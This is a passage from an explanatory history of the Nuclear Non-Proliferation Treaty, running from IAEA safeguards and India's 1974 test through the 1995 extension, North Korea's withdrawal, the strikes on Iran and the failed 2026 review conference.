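There is no sign that anyone stole plutonium in these cases, but they show how long it can take to confirm an innocent explanation. A government building a bomb would offer the same explanation. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the agency still could not be confident of detecting in time the loss of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants.

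Few non-nuclear-weapon states have had reprocessing plants, and the largest has yet to open. Rokkasho was supposed to be finished in 1997 and would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to Takubo and von Hippel's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements. The operator's latest plan puts the first plutonium in the second half of the 2027 financial year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Inspectors also have cameras, seals and process data, so anyone diverting plutonium would have to get past those as well as the annual material balance. The accounting works well for the typical country, which has a few reactors and no reprocessing. It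 is weakest at the plants that bring a country closest to a bomb, which Article IV lets any party build.

### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspections or clearly forbid peaceful explosions. India had also refused to join the NPT, so it had broken none of the treaty's rules.

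India's 1974 nuclear test embarrassed the exporters. A committee of them had spent three years listing the goods that Article III allowed parties to sell only under safeguards. But France, a major exporter, was outside the treaty, and the rule required inspections only of the goods themselves, so a buyer could keep the rest of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors.

In 1975 seven nuclear exporters began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, members asked buyers for IAEA safeguards, protection against theft, and a promise not to make nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

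They had in mind a current example from June 1975, when West Germany, weeks after ratifying the NPT, agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. The deal, worth about 12 billion marks, was the largest single export in West German history. Brazil was outside the treaty, but the sale was legal as long as safeguards covered what West Germany supplied. The guidelines were not legally binding, and they did not forbid such deals because members with reactors to sell would not have accepted a ban.

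The group's great advantage was that it could include France, which did not want to sign a treaty it considered a superpower project. France also did not want to help new countries get the bomb, or to lose orders to competitors that asked buyers fewer questions. The seven members could also act without buyers' consent, as the United States has since done with its controls on AI chips.

Many developing countries resented export controls because they thought Article IV had promised them technology that a private club of exporters was now withholding. Iran insisted on bringing up the controls in several committees of the 1995 conference, according to *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by the disarmament research group ACRONYM. Other countries thought exporters had been too lax. Tanzania wanted penalties for suppliers as well as for the countries they supplied.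 Jordan pointed out that every transaction needs a supplier and asked how countries had managed to break the treaty.

India's test in May 1974 also helped the treaty by leading the United States and Canada, which had been fairly relaxed about who ratified it, to press countries such as Italy and Japan much harder. Italy and Japan both ratified within about two years. Inspection terms and better relations with China had already made Japan's decision easier, so it is difficult to say how much the pressure added.

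### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the same centre and at sites it had never declared. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings on a routine visit.

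After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in the country. They found a nuclear weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. One of its methods was to separate isotopes with large electromagnets, which the United States had done in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Much of the equipment for this was ordinary industrial machinery that exporters had not thought to control. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash plan to make a bomb from safeguarded enriched uranium fuel before inspectors noticed, but the war ended that attempt.

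The discovery damaged the treaty's reputation, because Iraq had been a party in apparently good standing. It also gave governments the political will to change things that they had known about for years:

- In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections, including at undeclared sites.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met for more than a decade, added rules for machinery with both civilian and nuclear uses. Its members also agreed to make new sales only to non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, so a deal like Brazil's would no longer qualify.
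- In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a plan to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA analysis of samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. The plant was small enough for careful measurement to expose the false declaration. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that probably held waste from the undeclared separation. North Korea refused, and the agency, which could not force its way in, reported it to the Security Council.

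The agency could carry out part of Programme 93+2 under its existing agreements, while the rest needed new legal authority from each country. This second part became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, as the IAEA's glossary explains. A country that accepts it must also report on:

- uranium mines;
- nuclear research that involves no nuclear material;
- factories that make parts for enrichment machines;
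- every building on its nuclear sites;
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

Inspectors may visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after the enrichment machines have gone. When the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

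The protocol would have made Iraq's work at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. But it does not guarantee that inspectors will find a plant whose location nobody suspects, and Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded this. Lyman also worries that countries with a good record now get less frequent checks on their declared material, a poor trade in his view while the accounting remains so inexact. Because the protocol is voluntary, a government with something to hide can refuse it without violating the NPT.

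### South Africa, China and France

The last important holdouts joined between 1991 and 1995. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs during the 1980s. It dismantled them as the Cold War and white rule were ending, joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and admitted to the bombs only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then went through years of records to check that all the enriched uranium was accounted for. At the 1995 conference, South Africa's delegates warned that an industrially advanced country could get a nuclear capability with domestic enrichment and "very simple equipment", according to ACRONYM. They could judge this from their own country's program, and their warning implied that export controls could delay such a country but not stop it.

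China joined the treaty in March 1992 and France that August. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, while China had denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. Joining required little of them, because the 1967 cut-off date qualified them as nuclear-weapon states and they kept all their warheads. Staying out had been comfortable, but it became harder to defend. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, governments paid more attention to who was selling nuclear technology, and with nearly every other country inside the treaty, a nuclear power outside it looked like part of the problem.

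Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. All three agreed to give them up and joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. This avoided a difficult question about their status under the treaty, since none of them had been a separate nuclear power in 1967.

### The choices open in 1995

When the treaty's first 25-year term ended in 1995, the parties had to choose between extending it permanently and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Article X provided for only one such conference, so a badly chosen period could have ended the treaty.

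Selezneva describes the contest in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*. The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 with these proposals:

- **Indefinite extension.** The United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe wanted this.
- **One fixed period.** Nigeria had suggested 10 to 15 years, after which the treaty would end.
- **A series of fixed periods.** Venezuela proposed 25 years with options for more. Indonesia, Myanmar and Papua New Guinea wanted successive periods of a length to be decided later.
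- **Adjournment.** Egypt and Syria suggested suspending the conference and reconvening it later.

Extending the treaty for a series of periods could work in two ways. In January South Africa had suggested that the treaty continue only if the parties voted for it at the end of each period. Mexico had discussed a version in which it would continue unless they voted to stop. South Africa's version would have given critics far more power, because the nuclear powers would have had to win a majority every time.

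Supporters of indefinite extension needed 90 votes. In September 1994 American officials thought they had only 50 to 60. By March 1995 Russia's foreign intelligence service counted 70 states in favour, 38 that would accept indefinite extension with conditions, and three firmly against: Venezuela, Yemen and North Korea. The supporters were likely to win, but American officials worried that a narrow win would leave the treaty without much authority. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, was determined to avoid a vote.

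The American envoy, Thomas Graham, visited more than 50 countries. He preferred to meet members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mostly developing countries, one at a time to avoid facing them as a bloc. Some of the lobbying was rough. Venezuela and Mexico were both in economic trouble, and Washington had just lent Mexico $20 billion. Venezuela changed its position, and the head of its delegation resigned. Graham admitted that the United States had also tried to have Mexico's chief delegate, Miguel Marín Bosch, removed. Delegates argued for weeks over voting procedure, in part because a secret ballot would have shielded small countries from such pressure.

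All five nuclear powers also gave assurances to states without the bomb, a subject the superpowers had kept out of the treaty in 1968. The Security Council took note of their new statements on 11 April. Talks on a complete test ban were making progress in Geneva. At the end of April the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, and failed to agree on a common position. By then most parties supported a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, and Marín Bosch thought opposing it had become close to political suicide.

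### The package and the Middle East resolution

Dhanapala still needed the losing side to accept the result without a vote. He gathered about 20 influential delegations in a private group and held back the text on extension until they had agreed on two other decisions. The conference adopted all three on 11 May:

1. A stronger review process, based on a Canadian idea. Review conferences would take place every five years as a matter of course, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before.
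2. Principles and objectives, which South Africa had proposed. These included a complete test ban by 1996, talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
3. Indefinite extension of the treaty.

Egypt refused to support indefinite extension unless the conference acted on Israel's nuclear weapons. With 13 other Arab states, it drafted a resolution that called on Israel by name to join the treaty and accept safeguards. The United States would not agree. The final version, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, did not name Israel and called more generally for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Egypt, Syria and Iran were unhappy with the changes but did not want to be blamed for breaking the consensus. Dhanapala believed that without this resolution the conference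 would not have extended the treaty without a vote.

### What the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up

Selezneva notes that the extension was the only legally binding decision. She describes the rest of the package as a small concession by the United States and Russia. The other parties had given up a legal power that they could have used again every few years, in return for political promises, some of which the nuclear powers later failed to keep. Many had foreseen this. George Bunn, who had helped to negotiate the original treaty, predicted in 1994 that most parties would prefer a series of extensions so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

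They had grounds for wanting to. The treaty called for an end to the arms race "at an early date", and Venezuela told the conference that this could not mean 25 years later. The non-aligned countries pointed out that nuclear stockpiles were still larger than in 1970, despite recent cuts. Even the European Union split, according to ACRONYM, when Austria, Ireland and Sweden refused to join a statement that the arms race had ceased.

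The power they gave up was harder to use than it looked, however, because letting the treaty lapse would also have released their neighbours from their promises. Egypt might have gained a way to press Israel but lost its main legal protection against an Iranian or Iraqi bomb. South Africa's foreign minister told the conference that a fixed term would erode confidence in the treaty, and a government that doubts whether a ban will exist in ten years has reason to start preparing for its end now. The nuclear powers could count on most countries valuing the treaty too much to let it lapse. But a threat can win concessions even when it is unlikely to be carried out, and this one produced the 1995 package.

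Once the treaty was permanent, a dissatisfied party could complain at a review conference or withdraw. The 1995 conference was also supposed to review how governments had carried out the treaty since 1990, but its disarmament committee could not agree on Israel, NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, or how far the nuclear powers had kept their promise to disarm. The conference ended on 12 May, the day after it made the treaty permanent, without a joint statement on whether members were honouring it.

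## 1995–2026: Disputes over disarmament, withdrawal and unequal treatment

After the treaty became permanent, states with complaints raised them at the review conferences and in court, and many of them wrote a second treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The nuclear-weapon states also complained, mainly about Iran and North Korea, which left the original treaty.

### The World Court and Article VI

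In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges answered in July 1996 that using them would generally break the laws of war, but they could not say whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this main point, and the president's casting vote decided it.

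Article VI requires states to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. In 1996, all fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them. When Mexico proposed the duty in 1967, it asked only that states pursue negotiations.

The opinion was not binding, and the nuclear-weapon states did not accept the judges' reading. Christopher Ford, then the American envoy for nonproliferation, argued in 2007 that a country promising to negotiate in good faith cannot be promising that the talks will succeed, because success depends on other governments. France has stressed that Article VI also mentions general and complete disarmament, which would cover every country's conventional forces.

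The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014, seeking a binding ruling on disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those states had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The judges dismissed all three in 2016 because they thought no legal dispute had existed before the Marshall Islands sued.

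Ford has a point, since no government can produce an agreement alone. But a government that refuses to negotiate breaks the duty on either reading, and by that test the record in 2026 is poor. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating with each other to limit or reduce their arsenals. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, thinks none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying.

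### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The parties also called for:

- the complete test ban treaty, which had opened for signature in 1996, to take effect;
- a treaty within five years to end the production of fissile material for weapons;
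- the United States and Russia to keep their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Talks on fissile material have never begun. The test ban is still not in force, and Kimball counts the United States, Russia and China among nine holdouts on ratification.

George W. Bush's administration regarded the 13 steps as political statements that it was free to drop, and its refusal to reaffirm them was one reason the 2005 conference failed. Barack Obama was more sympathetic, and in 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan. According to a policy brief from CIRGOM, a research group at Université Laval in Quebec, governments have largely failed to carry out either set of promises, particularly on disarmament.

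This was the weakness of the 1995 bargain, because a new president could disown a political promise without breaking the treaty.

### Warhead numbers and the end of New START

The nuclear powers' best answer to the complaint about disarmament is that the number of warheads has fallen. The world had about 38,000 when the treaty came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. By January 2025 it had about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

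Nearly all of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, and it owed more to the end of the Cold War than to Article VI. The pace of reduction has also slowed greatly, while China's arsenal has grown to at least 600 warheads.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball notes that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, and in May it was still urging the United States to agree.

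The nuclear-weapon states mostly reply by blaming one another. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States criticised China's build-up at the conference and accused it of a secret nuclear test in 2020. The United States wanted talks among all five nuclear-weapon states. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme and that the United States has threatened to resume testing.

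China can reasonably argue that countries with thousands of warheads should reduce their arsenals first. But as China's own arsenal grows, it becomes harder to win support in Washington for an agreement that limits only the United States and Russia.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

By the mid-2010s, many governments had given up waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm and decided to write a ban without them. Austria, Mexico, Ireland, South Africa and others led the effort, and in July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it. The ban came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by 2025.

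The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bars its parties from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another country station them on their territory. Supporters regard the treaty as one of the measures that Article VI of the NPT calls for. They also wanted nuclear weapons to carry the same stigma as chemical and biological weapons, which other treaties already ban.

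No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never would, because a ban did not address the security problems that made them rely on nuclear deterrence. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states said the treaty contradicted the NPT and could undermine it.

Their fear that the ban will harm the NPT looks exaggerated, since all the ban's members are bound to go without nuclear weapons anyway and none has left the NPT to join it. The other objection is harder to answer, because a treaty that binds only countries without nuclear weapons cannot remove any. Its influence on the countries that have them depends on public opinion, which affects democracies more than it affects Russia or North Korea.

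### North Korea's withdrawal

On withdrawal, the complaints often came from the nuclear-weapon states. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, soon after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, it gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

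The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Most other governments thought a new withdrawal required a new notice period, but by April that period had also passed.

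North Korea also had about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching since the freeze. It extracted their plutonium and tested a bomb in October 2006. Richard Rosecrance had warned the State Department about this loophole in 1968.

The treaty had no remedy for three reasons:

- Each state judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, so nobody could reject North Korea's explanation.
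- A departing state does not have to give up the equipment or material it acquired as a member.
- Any penalty had to come from the Security Council, where China could use its veto. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action until after the 2006 test, when it imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty.

Western governments later proposed holding an emergency meeting whenever a state gave notice of withdrawal, and letting suppliers take back what they had sold. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Many non-aligned countries resisted further changes because they saw them as another tightening of the rules for states without the bomb, while the nuclear powers' own duties stayed vague. An AI agreement with the same exit clause would have the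 same gap, since a country could build up computing power and expertise as a member and then leave.

The parties have never formally decided whether North Korea has left the treaty. The UN still counts it among the 191 parties, and officials have kept its nameplate off the table at meetings to avoid the question.

### The exemption for India

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, neither country could make new nuclear purchases from the group's members. In 2005 President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to change this for India alone.

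India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rule. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand agreed only after heavy American lobbying.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states thought this rewarded India for staying out of the treaty. They had agreed not to build the bomb partly to gain access to nuclear trade, and India now had that access as well as the bomb. Imported fuel for its power stations would also let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons.

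American officials replied that India had broken no treaty, had never shared its weapons technology and was not going to disarm, so inspecting most of its reactors was better than inspecting very few. This was a fair description of India, but other countries could see that a state might refuse the treaty, wait long enough and get much of what members received. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused because Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China supplied Pakistan with more reactors anyway, arguing that an earlier contract covered them.

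### Israel and the Middle East

Israel has never joined the treaty or publicly admitted to having nuclear weapons, although outsiders estimate it has about 90. Historians believe that in 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join as long as Israel did not test or announce a weapon.

In 2010 the parties agreed to follow up their 1995 resolution on the Middle East with a conference in 2012 on a regional zone without nuclear weapons. The conference never took place, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013 in protest. The 2015 review conference ended without agreement because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan to hold the Middle East conference whether or not Israel agreed to the agenda.

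The United States replies that Israel cannot violate a treaty it never signed, and that a zone has to come from talks among the region's countries. Both points are correct. But Washington has put far more pressure on Iran, which has no known weapon, than on Israel, and Arab diplomats have raised this at every review conference since.

### The attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites

Iran is a party to the NPT and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments think it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in return for strict limits on enrichment. President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

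The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent was not in itself a violation. The IAEA's board did find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, but for failing to explain traces of undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a war that also damaged nuclear facilities.

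Iran complains that in 2025 two states with nuclear weapons, Israel and the United States, bombed the safeguarded plants of a state without them. The United States, one of the treaty's founders, replies that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to a level with no civilian purpose. Israel had also bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, but the United States took no part in that attack and joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning it.

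The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left inspectors not knowing where the existing material was. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, and by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

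Iran also described a site at Isfahan as an enrichment plant just before the first strikes. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began but had to cancel. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the site is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

### Iran's position in December 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as expecting inspections to go ahead, but they did not resume at the bombed sites. Also in June, the agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance because Iran was refusing access.

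On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure and have called the report legally baseless.

The permanent members of the Security Council disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore six UN resolutions on Iran, and Britain says these came back into force on 28 September 2025. Russia and China say the Council no longer has a mandate to deal with Iran's nuclear programme (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft resolution to extend UN monitoring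 of the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

In November the IAEA reported that Iran was refusing even to discuss inspections while the American president threatened more attacks. Iran also said it was committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allowed. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand access to bombed sites while it was unwilling to condemn the bombing.

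Iran is nonetheless still in the treaty. In September one member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to leave, arguing that, after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that senior officials had ruled this out. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, since announcing it earlier would hurt the country without any benefit, according to the Egyptian news site Veto (2026). On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that members were ready to pass an exit law quickly if the leadership decided on one, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета.

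Iran therefore remains legally bound to admit inspectors, but nobody can make it do so. It may also find membership useful, because Russia and China would find it harder to defend a country that had given notice of withdrawal.

### The 2026 review conference

Review conferences work by consensus, so a single objection can prevent agreement. They had failed before, as in 1980, but never three times in a row.

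| Conference | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13 practical steps | None that lasted |
| 2005 | No agreement | American refusal to reaffirm the steps of 2000, and disputes over Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | 64-point action plan | None that lasted |
| 2015 | No agreement | Terms for a conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's objection to wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia |
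| 2026 | No agreement | The sentence on Iran |

The latest conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May. On the first day the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice presidents, a largely ceremonial job. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, circulated a draft unusually early so that delegates would have time to negotiate. The draft shrank from 13 pages in the first version to eight in the last.

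The section on disarmament lost the most. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last versions and lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including:

- references to the urgency of nuclear disarmament;
- the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently;
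- criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals;
- wording on a successor to New START and on promises not to use nuclear weapons first;
- a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons;
- firmer language on legally binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons.

Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states as working together methodically to remove specific commitments. They even removed a call to begin disarmament negotiations, which Article VI already obliges them to pursue. The last draft still mentioned Article VI but called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The United States, Russia and China could barely discuss arms control with one another, but they cooperated to resist commitments that other countries wanted from them. Washington and Moscow had also cooperated at other countries' expense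 in the 1960s, but that cooperation had produced a treaty.

The five nuclear-weapon states did not get everything they wanted. The United States tried to delete language supporting the test ban treaty, but most other countries insisted on keeping it.

Viet also cut subjects on which he saw no hope of agreement. On the final night he dropped paragraphs on nuclear sharing and North Korea's weapons, and a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. The cuts on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were apparently concessions to Russia, and they upset South Korea, Japan and several European governments. A plan to make the nuclear-weapon states discuss their disarmament reports with other parties was also scaled back. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the discussions would have been required only in the next review cycle, in a "private plenary" that probably excluded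 civil society.

### The sentence on Iran

Early drafts covered Iran at length, including the findings against it and the attacks on its facilities. The last draft had only one paragraph on Iran, in square brackets to show that delegates had not agreed on it. The paragraph expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

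Article II already forbids this for Iran and every other non-nuclear-weapon state, so the sentence added no legal duty. The dispute was about naming Iran. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran refused to be the only country named in that way and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on it. A general passage that did not mention Iran became stronger. Soldier of the Pen's *international safeguards at 2026 npt* (2026), a blog that compared the drafts, notes that a request for "maximum restraint" became a strong appeal not to attack or threaten nuclear facilities.

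Viet could have forced somebody to object in public by putting the draft to the conference, but he chose not to. He said no single state had blocked consensus, because there was no consensus to block. The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage and said the review conference might have lost its relevance. Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm.

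The quarrel over Iran probably hid a wider lack of interest. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day in New York, found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether such a weak draft passed. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) quotes Viet himself calling the failure "not surprising".

### What the parties still agreed on

The parties formally agreed on little in New York. They set the next review conference for 2031, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before. The Netherlands and others had suggested 2030, without success. On the last afternoon, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia, China and Iran refused to accept one part of the package without the rest.

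Agreement on the treaty itself was much broader. Governments from every region said they supported it, and 116 of them signed a joint statement on disarmament education. Even the disputed draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, pointed out that all the legal obligations remained in force. She also warned the treaty's five nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep honoring their promises if the five did not carry out their own.

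Experts disagree about how much a failed conference matters. Before the meeting, some diplomats and experts argued that the treaty works from day to day without an agreed document. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing" and thinks a treaty's strength depends on governments continuing to accept and invest in it. The treaty's day-to-day work can indeed continue, because inspections and export controls have never depended on review conferences, and the 2005 failure did little visible harm. But the conferences are now the main place where states without the bomb can hold the nuclear powers to their side of the bargain. Chatham House recalls that in 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union set aside a bitter rivalry to help one succeed. Even if the next conference succeeds in 2031, the parties will have gone 21 years without an agreed review.

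## Did the treaty keep the number of nuclear states low?

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, when Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine. The CIA was also too pessimistic after the treaty came into force. In 1975, a year after India's nuclear test, it listed ten countries that might be next (Robichaud, Asterisk), but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since.

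These forecasts cannot show how many countries the treaty kept from building a bomb. Some countries that could build one never wanted to, and others had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with the treaty.

### The countries that stopped

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten (today's nine nuclear states and South Africa) acquired weapons they could deliver. The other 21 never got a bomb. These totals are uncertain, since another summary of the paper puts the number of programmes at sixteen.

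The eight countries that McNamara expected to have the bomb by 1973 divided evenly:

| Country | Built nuclear weapons? | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, first test in 1964 | 1992 |
| Israel | Yes, though it has never said so | Never |
| India | Yes, first test in 1974 | Never |
| South Africa | Yes, then dismantled them | 1991 |
| Sweden | No | 1970 |
| Australia | No | 1973 |
| West Germany | No | 1975 |
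| Japan | No | 1976 |

All four countries that built the bomb did so outside the treaty, and the four that never built one had all joined by 1976. This is consistent with the treaty having worked, but we would expect the same pattern if it had done nothing, because a country that had already decided against the bomb had little reason to refuse to join.

### The selection problem

Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look very effective even if it had no effect. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb and that the treaty changes nobody's plans. If 85 of the 90 uninterested countries join, along with 2 of the 10 interested ones, then 2 of the 87 members will pursue the bomb, or about 2 percent. Outside the treaty, 8 of 13 will, or about 62 percent.

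The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that this is roughly what happened, and that the NPT is an effect of restraint rather than a cause of it. Sweden fits his argument. It had studied nuclear weapons since the 1940s but had largely given up the idea of building them by the time it signed in 1968.

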